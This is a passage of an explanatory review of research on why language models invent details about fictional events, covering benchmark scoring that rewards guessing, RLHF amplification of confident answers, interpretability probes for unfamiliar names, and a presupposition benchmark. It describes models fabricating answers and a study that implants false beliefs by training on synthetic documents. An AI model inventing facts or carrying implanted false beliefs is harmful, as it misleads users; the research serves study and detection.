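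Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

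The paper's formal statement about guessing assumes that at least one answer other than an abstention would be marked right. That is false for the Dock Hill strike, which never happened, so any date scores zero under any marking scheme. If scoring leads models to invent a strike, it must be because the habit of guessing, which earns marks on answerable questions, carries over to unanswerable ones. This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

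The claim that test scores shape models is also less directly supported than the arithmetic. The paper shows that most prominent tests reward guessing and says that developers optimise for them, but it includes no experiment that trains one model under each scoring rule and compares the two. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank abstaining above giving a wrong answer, so a developer can want models to abstain and still be reluctant to publish the lower accuracy that results.

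### Telling the model the penalty

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The *Nature* paper adds the idea of stating them in the question, which it calls an "open rubric". The prompt might say that a wrong answer loses three points or, equivalently, that abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit. A model given this information can guess when a wrong answer would be harmless and otherwise abstain.

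Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change developers' incentives by checking when a simple safeguard against hallucination improved results. The model answers the question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried it on SimpleQA with four models. The first two columns of figures give accuracy when the question did not mention scoring, and the last two give the average score when the prompt set the threshold at 0.5, equivalent to a penalty of one point.

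| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, without safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who reports accuracy would leave the safeguard out, while one who reports the penalised score would include it. Penalising errors without announcing the penalty also favoured the safeguard, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Most of the incentive therefore comes from the penalty itself. Announcing the penalty helped the models choose when to answer and raised the score of every model in the table, with or without the safeguard.

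The paper also reports that the safeguard helps when the announced penalty is zero. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers used a different procedure here, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

Models do respond to the instruction. When told that only correct answers earn credit, GPT-5-mini cut its abstentions from 63.2 per cent of questions to 1.5 per cent and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. It had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly, as well as many it would get wrong. But with announced penalties of 3 and 9 points for an error, all four models in the table overestimated their chances of being right and, without the safeguard, scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

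Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely state a confidence threshold, and that questions without a rubric are closer to real use. The student who asks when the Dock Hill strike ended, for example, will not include a marking scheme. Their experiment does not show whether training on open rubrics would make a model more careful when no rubric is present.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

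*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a ranking published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalises errors. It tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it left unanswered or answered in part. All of the questions have right answers, so this rate differs from the one in tests with invented names, which is the share of replies that do not abstain.

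In the current results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between those figures implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to get 21 per cent right, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57 per cent (between 51 and 63 allowing for rounding). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each.

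LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, ranks third-lowest, at 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues predicted that small models could be good at abstaining. They point out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, whereas one with a little has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Abstaining doesn't require much knowledge, and even a model with a great deal of it may not abstain when it should.

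On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 per cent against 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 per cent against 63.6). These rates imply that Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the two models had the same net score. If each wrong answer had lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5 would have been ahead, at about −0.6 against −4.2. A penalised score therefore depends on a judgement about how much worse an error is than a blank.

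Models have improved a great deal on such questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, the best net scores were barely above zero. The test is now also one of nine that make up the company's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although a developer can still raise the net score as much by adding a right answer as by withholding a wrong one.

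Knowledge of real strikes does not help a model answer a question about the invented Dock Hill strike, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how it will reply. Its willingness to abstain is probably a better guide, though a model might treat a question about an invented event differently from a hard question about a real one.

### Raters who cannot check

The human ratings used in post-training could also favour invention. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters choose between two replies to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its scores to adjust the language model.

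Suppose a rater compares two replies about the Dock Hill strike. One is the invented paragraph, with details such as the eleven weeks and the house coal, and the other is "I have no record of this strike." A rater who looks the strike up will prefer the second reply, but one with forty more comparisons to finish may well choose the paragraph because it looks like an answer.

Training can greatly amplify a slight preference of this kind. If raters chose the invented answer over the admission of ignorance 60 per cent of the time, to take a hypothetical figure, the usual reward model would give it a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard formulation, ideal training multiplies the odds between two replies by *e* raised to the difference in reward divided by β, a setting that limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor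 of about 58, so a model that began by giving each reply half the time would give the invented answer about 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal and has other objectives, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into a reply the model gives almost every time.

This explanation applies more directly to fictitious events than the one about tests, because a hurried rater might give credit for an invented date for Dock Hill, while an answer key would not. The evidence for it is less direct, though. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning weakened the match. A preference for confident answers could have caused this, but so could other parts of the training, and a model can't invent a strike when answering multiple-choice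 questions. The preprint also cites studies in which learning from human feedback reduced falsehoods, particularly conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of those without looking anything up, but they would need to check claims about an obscure pit dispute.

### Whether some invention is unavoidable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, accept that tests reward fabrication but argue that better scoring could never be enough, because hallucination is also a mathematical necessity. Their first proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the truth so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's reply, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least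 once.

A further theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof has a gap. It assigns question *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it still shows only one error per model. Returning to each model again and again would repair the proof. Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so any model that always answers must be wrong infinitely often.

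Kalai and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind with a counterexample. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Both sides can be right because they treat abstentions differently. The diagonal proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it isn't the stipulated answer, and the halting proof allows the model to output only yes or no. The theorems show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also believe, but they don't show that a model must answer rather than abstain.

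The database program would make a poor assistant, however, and a harder objection concerns the drawbacks of abstention. The preprint cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid responses. A model that never invents a strike may therefore have to decline some questions about real strikes.

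Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model with a finite number of parameters has to compress what it learns, and will lose some arbitrary details, such as dates, because they do not compress. This is a good reason to expect mistakes about a real strike that one local newspaper reported. It is less relevant to Dock Hill, which never happened and so has no date for the model to lose. To abstain in that case, a model only needs some way to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

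## How a model tells a known name from an unknown one

Researchers can measure how familiar a name is to a model before the model starts its reply. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in several of the experiments below, each vector has 2,304 of them. Some combinations of activations, called directions, rise and fall with a property of the text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative. At least one direction seems to track whether the model can recall anything about a name.

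### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vector *x* as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* is its strength in this vector, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few directions are active at once. A person can often describe what activates each direction.

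The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and tested Gemma 2 models on facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. They then gave each direction a separation score, which is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do, or the reverse for a direction that marks known names. For example, a hypothetical direction active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

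Some of the published examples resemble the invented strike at Dock Hill because they slightly alter a familiar name. "12 Angry Men" activates the direction for known names, while "20 Angry Men" activates the one for unknown names. The same happens with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". In these cases the model responds to the whole name, even though most of the words in it are familiar.

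To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one of them to the vectors at the end of the name and of the question. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to that direction, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name direction had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

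The researchers found these directions in the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. This signal works partly by changing attention. Some of the model's later components attend more to known names and move facts from the name to the end of the question, where the model uses them to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for famous names.

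The additions were large, about twice the size of the vector itself. Their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also imperfect, because a model can correctly guess two facts about someone it doesn't know.

### A default towards declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for part of the network, using 30 million "features" that often correspond to something a person can describe. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or inhibited others, then tested their explanation by changing those features in the original model.

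One of their prompts concerns Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Haiku. When Haiku continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport he plays, it outputs an apology and a statement that it cannot find a definitive record of him. In the chat, sport-related features still promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The chat format activates this group whatever the question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Haiku therefore declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default.

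When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies that he plays basketball. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the unknown name, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess. When they inhibited those features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

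A familiar name can also inhibit the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough for Karpathy, Haiku also declined to name a paper by him.

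The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar name

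Neither study tested invented events, so applying their findings to Dock Hill is inference. The name as a whole is unfamiliar, and "20 Angry Men" suggests that a model could detect this even though it has often seen the words "miners' strike". But the model can also say a lot about miners' strikes, and Lindsey and colleagues propose that familiar topics, as well as familiar names, inhibit the "can't answer" features. Dock Hill might then resemble the Karpathy case, in which the model finds the name familiar enough to start answering but has no facts to give. The form of the question may also matter, since Jung and Gonen found that models often recognise that a concept is invented when asked whether it exists, but struggle more when asked about its details.

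Events pose a further difficulty because many have purely descriptive names. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model stores a frequent name almost as if it were a single vocabulary item, and that the vector at the name's last token is enough to recover the whole name. Rarer names have no such entry, so the model has to work from their parts. It would presumably treat the invented "Dock Hill miners' strike" this way, but it would do the same with the names of many real strikes recorded in archives.

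*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) ran a more direct test, measuring how unpredictable historical prompts were to a model of classical Chinese. This measure, called perplexity, is 30 when the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. With 92 prompts in each group, perplexity was 31.3 for real history, 74.7 for fabricated history and 132.8 for real figures doing things they never did. The model had apparently learned which people belong with which events, as well as which names are common. By analogy, a sentence that sent Herbert Samuel to settle the strike at Dock Hill might have a higher perplexity than one that sent an invented arbitrator.

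The averages for real and fabricated prompts differed by about one standard deviation, so the two groups overlap. If perplexities followed a bell curve, a random fabricated prompt would be less predictable than a random real one about 77 per cent of the time. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts text it is given, and a model could predict a description of an event poorly and still write about that event.

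Gemma 2 2B seems to make up answers about invented names even though its activations distinguish them from real ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the model's chat version about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They trained a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to classify a name as real or invented. From the fifth layer on, the probe separated the two perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions with invented names.

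In a second, harder set of questions, the model declined to answer 40 per cent of those with obviously invented names but only 13 per cent of those with plausible ones. Each group had only 30 questions, so 13 per cent means four refusals. The plausible group included "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", about an invented event much like the strike at Dock Hill. The probe's perfect detection was on the easier questions, and the paper does not report whether the probe also classified the treaty as invented. The model may have made up signatories despite an internal signal that the treaty was unfamiliar, or the signal may have been weak because the name was so plausible.

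Galeone and colleagues think the model has a signal that a name is invented, but that this signal is poorly connected to its output. They compared a direction that detects invented names with one that promotes words of refusal. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.12, where identical directions would give 1 and unrelated ones, with this many dimensions, a magnitude of about 0.02. Adding the detecting direction, rotated 15 degrees towards the refusing one, raised refusals on the plausible inventions from 13 to 60 per cent, and the model wrongly declined only 1 of 55 questions about real things. The angle does not determine behaviour, though, since it was similar in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined every question about an invented name in a small test.

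These results seem to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who got the same small Gemma model to decline almost everything by strengthening a single direction. When Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times, refusals did not change. The location of the feature may explain the difference. It was in layer 22 of 26, while the effective direction was in the middle layers, where it could still affect more of the network. No experiment has compared the two under the same conditions.

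### Familiar names and real names

The signal measures how familiar a name is, which is only loosely related to whether the named thing exists. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two by testing four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names, with 42 of each in every category. In the main test, the models were asked to say in one sentence who a given athlete was.

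Besides training a probe, Brzezinka used a simpler measure that needs no labelled examples. It captures how strongly a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the activity is *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ², and the measure is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ². This equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if four neurons share it equally. For each model, the table gives the result for athletes from either this measure or a related one based on entropy, whichever did better. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

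| Comparison | Concentration of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented athletes | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure real athletes | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented athletes | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

These models distinguish obscure athletes from famous ones about as sharply as they distinguish invented athletes from famous ones. They can partly tell obscure athletes from invented ones, but this may be because invented names have slightly unusual spellings. If the same is true of events, a model that declined to write about any strike it didn't recognize would also decline to write about many real ones.

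The Polish models almost never declined to answer. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, even though two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people. The prompts asked for one sentence, which may have discouraged caution, although a refusal can also fit in one sentence.

Familiarity with a name was also a poor guide to accuracy. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading it described none of the 42 famous ones correctly in all five attempts. The largest model described 19 of them correctly in all five. Many of the errors were invented achievements for a correctly identified person, as when a model credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A model could likewise recognise the name of a real and famous strike and still make up how long it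 lasted.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examines what a name contributes to a model's activations. The method translates an activation vector into the words it favours, then subtracts the result for a generic sentence without the name. Tesla's name added "alternating current" and Curie's added "radioactivity". The names of invented inventors, such as "Ludvig von Vogelkirche", added only fragments of themselves. But the spread of the model's next-word probabilities alone could not distinguish a confident memory from a confident invention. Examining the activations as well as the probabilities may therefore help a program find inventions in finished prose.

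### Flagging inventions as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built such a program. Their probes score each token while the model is writing it, so they can flag an invented name, date or citation in the middle of a long answer. For token *i*, with activations *h*ᵢ, the probe computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

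where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A name or date receives the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits a phrase such as "in October 1925", in which only the year might be wrong.

To train the probes, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers on subjects including legal cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and reference, and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated the last two as hallucinations, so a real strike that the search failed to find would be labelled a hallucination. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling method found 81 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items.

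On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe, which also adjusted the model's weights slightly, scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A plain linear probe scored 0.87, and measures based on the model's uncertainty scored about 0.71. When set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of supported items, the best probe caught 72 per cent of unsupported ones. If an account of Dock Hill contained 10 invented items and 30 real ones, the probe would on average flag about seven of the invented items and three of the real ones.

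The probes are better suited to details than to relationships. They can flag an invented union official. But if the text said that Herbert Samuel addressed the strikers at Dock Hill, his name would be real and the connection would be false. The researchers note that their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, but they did not design the method to detect false connections.

A probe attached to one model also works on text that another model wrote, with scores typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. So some of the signal must come from how a model processes unsupported details it reads, rather than from the writing model's own uncertainty.

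Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. On short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 per cent and got under 30 per cent of those right. Stopping it raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

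### Training a model on events that never happened

If thousands of web pages described the invented strike at Dock Hill, a later model might learn about it the same way it learns about real strikes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, a model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

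Several of the facts were about invented events. In one, Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after Llama's training data ended. In another, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022, which contradicts the training data. Other facts were technical errors or absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The trained models used the plausible facts in tasks that did not mention them. They mostly stuck to these facts when told their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with a second model. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made little difference. The models dropped the absurd facts more easily.

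The researchers also looked for a direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes on these 40 subjects and 20 others on which the model had received no special training, leaving out one subject each time. The probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training, the probes caught more of the earlier events. Even a successful probe might be responding to the odd style of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

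The scores for recent events need some caution. The unmodified model already rated many of the false versions as more likely than the truth, because the researchers had picked surprising real events. The scores also exclude replies in which the model declined to answer. On open questions about these events, the unmodified model declined about half the time because the events were too recent, while the trained models declined about a fifth of the time. This difference would be expected if becoming familiar with an event inhibits a default towards declining, but Slocum and colleagues did not examine the features involved.

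Models abandon a false fact more easily when it appears only in the prompt. In the same study, models given only a persuasive description of the event used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise by training a model to accept any facts placed in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts more easily in conversation than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A leaflet about Dock Hill pasted into the prompt would probably influence a model less durably than many web pages in its training data.

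Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used invented events to study how models learn facts. They had GPT-4o devise 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They wrote questions about the events and kept those that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. Then they trained base models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text.

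Training on the documents improved the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about the events, more so in larger models. Training on the fact sheets helped least, even though the models memorised the sheets almost completely. Models seem better able to use facts elsewhere when they learn them from varied prose rather than a bare list.

Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers held back from training, almost as much as on questions about events in the training documents. Some of the fictional documents may have overlapped in content. The models had probably also learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, so they could pick the most likely answer without having read about the event. Similarly, a model that seems to know about a particular strike could partly be using what it knows about strikes in general.

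*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that training on unfamiliar facts changes how much attention a model gives to people's names, and that the resulting hallucinations spread mainly through shared wording. Adding some familiar facts late in training helped restore that attention and reduce the hallucinations. Training on documents about Dock Hill might therefore make a model more likely to invent details of other pit strikes described in the same terms, though no one has tested this.

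## What models do when a request assumes the event is real

A model that answers "no" to "Was there a Dock Hill miners' strike?" may still give a date when asked "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike end?" Only the second question assumes that the strike happened. Jung and Gonen measured how much this assumption matters by running 23 models on some or all of *PHANTOMBENCH*. Other researchers have tried similar tests with invented film scenes and nonsensical technical questions.

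### Building the names and scoring the replies

Jung and Gonen invented events by recombining parts of the names of real events from Wikidata. A program joined two- or three-word phrases found in many names, such as "Battle for", with rarer words, such as "Wagner", to make names like "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, the program fused pieces of words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and put the result into a real term to make "entermolecule chemistry".

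After the search of Dolma removed names already in use and a cap of 20 uses per frame removed some repetitive ones, 62,411 names remained. Of these, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical, and 25,510 are entities, a label that covers events, places and creative works. The entities include 1,168 historical events, 680 accidents and 300 natural disasters. The Dock Hill strike belongs to a separate group of 1,854 "social issues".

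The researchers then asked models four kinds of question about each name. For an event, typical wordings are "Is 'X' a real event?", "What is the event 'X' about?", "When did the event 'X' happen?" and "Where was the event 'X' held?" Only the existence question leaves open whether the event took place. The score is the hallucination rate:

HR = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ **1**[Abstain(*r*ᵢ) = False]

Here *N* is the number of replies, and the bracket is 1 if reply *r*ᵢ doesn't abstain and 0 if it does. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each reply abstains. It is told that the name is invented, so it needs no knowledge of history and only has to decide whether the reply treats the thing as real without enough caveats. As a check, four people labelled 120 replies, and the judge agreed with them at least as often as any one of them agreed with the others.

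### Asking whether it happened and asking when

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test. Across all categories, they failed to abstain on an average of 16.2 per cent of existence questions and 33.4 per cent of questions about what a name meant. The table gives their hallucination rates, in per cent, for the 1,168 historical events.

| Model | Is it real? | What was it about? | When? | Where? |
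|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 45.5 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.7 | 90.2 | 81.1 | 87.1 |
| Average for historical events | 16.8 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 34.3 |
| Average for all categories | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

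Gemma 3 12B raised the averages considerably, describing 1,054 of the 1,168 events as if they had happened. Without it, the average for historical events falls sharply, to 10 per cent when models were asked whether the event happened and 22 per cent when they were asked what it was about, but the gap remains. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the pattern, as it was more likely to confirm that an invented event was real than to give a date for it.

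Models invented dates and places more often for historical events than for the average category, perhaps because accounts of battles nearly always give both. The rates were lower for "social issues" such as the Dock Hill strike, at 19 per cent for dates and 28 per cent for places.

Jung and Gonen tested some other models on a smaller sample of 1,200 entities, 100 from each category. Users can set how much GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasons before it replies.

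| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |

With low reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B wrongly accepted fewer than one in twenty invented names when asked whether the thing existed, but gave a location four times out of five when asked where to find it. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a smaller gap, but it accepted invented names more often than the previous version did on all four questions.

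Presupposition is the obvious explanation for why the wording matters so much, but the questions also differ in the replies they allow. "No" is an ordinary answer to "Is this a real event?", while a question about a date has no ordinary answer that denies the event. "When, if ever, did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" asks for a date without assuming a strike, so questions like it would help separate the two effects. The range of possible answers may also matter. Models did worse on invented terms when asked about uses or related concepts than when asked about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is because almost any plausible answer fits a question about uses or related concepts.

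A model may also be more likely to accept a presupposition it can use in its answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared usable unsupported premises with equally coherent ones that had no bearing on the answer, and found that models adopted only the usable ones. If this carries over to history, a user who asks how much each man at Dock Hill lost in wages over the eleven weeks is more likely to get an uncritical reply than one who mentions the strike in passing, because the model needs the strike's length to calculate the loss.

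People also ask such questions outside experiments. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* cites a 2021 finding by Kim and colleagues that about 21 per cent of the unanswerable questions people naturally ask contain a presupposition nobody can verify.

### Abstentions that contain inventions

The hallucination rate counts every abstention as a success, but some abstaining replies still contain invented details. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them closely. Twenty-three made specific claims about something related to the invented name, and 11 of those, or 17 per cent of the whole sample, included false information. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", for instance, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017.

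A reader might find the collision more believable because it follows an admission of doubt. If 17 per cent of all abstentions contained an invention, a model with a published hallucination rate of 10 per cent would invent something in about a quarter of its replies. The sample is too small and too mixed to support that figure for any particular model, but it suggests that published rates understate how often users read something false.

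Other abstentions don't correct the false presupposition. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions by type, and in one type the model declines to give the detail but treats the thing as real. An example would be "The Dock Hill strike has no single agreed end date." It contains no invented date, but the student who asked would still believe the strike happened. This type was more common for well-known real things, where it is often the right reply, than for invented ones.

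Changing the subject without saying so can be equally misleading. Asked about the invented term "deathinducing excitation", a model might describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex" without mentioning the switch. Such a reply is hard for the judge to score, because the description may be accurate but about something else.

### Larger models and models that reason

When asked where an invented entity was, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 33 per cent. The rate fell with each larger version, to 16 per cent at 14 billion parameters, but rose to 43 per cent at 32 billion, the highest of the versions tested. Jung and Gonen report a similar rise in the Llama family, from 4 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 36 per cent at 70 billion. That comparison is weaker because the smaller model is Llama 3.1 and the larger is Llama 3.3, so they may differ in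 training as well as size.

The reasoning models in the test did worse than most of the others on questions that presuppose an invented entity exists. They include GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which gave locations for 64 per cent of invented entities. But these models differ from the rest in many ways besides reasoning, so it is fairer to compare GPT-OSS 20B at two reasoning settings. It answered as if the entities existed less often when it reasoned more.

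Even that fall is uncertain, because at the medium setting GPT-OSS 20B often reached its length limit before it had finished reasoning. It completed only 48 per cent of its replies to date questions about entities, and the rate of 38 per cent covers only those replies. Depending on the unfinished replies, the rate for all the questions could be anywhere from 18 to 70 per cent, a range that includes the 56 per cent it scored at the low setting. At the high setting it finished fewer than 5 per cent of its replies to questions about meaning, dates or places, and Jung and Gonen left those results out.

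*AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a broader range of unanswerable questions, and Jung and Gonen cite its finding that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. That finding is about training, not about letting an already trained model reason for longer, which might even help if the extra steps lead it to notice that it can recall nothing about the name.

### How realistic the invented names are

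*PHANTOMBENCH* uses randomly generated names, and many look random. Its historical events include "Hama Battle of Fort", and its holidays include "Octave of Florian". Two English speakers rated 60 entity names from one to five without knowing which were real. Invented names averaged 2.64 for how specific they sounded, compared with 3.62 for rare real names. For how well formed they sounded, the averages were 3.71 and 4.29, though a difference of that size could be due to chance in so small a sample.

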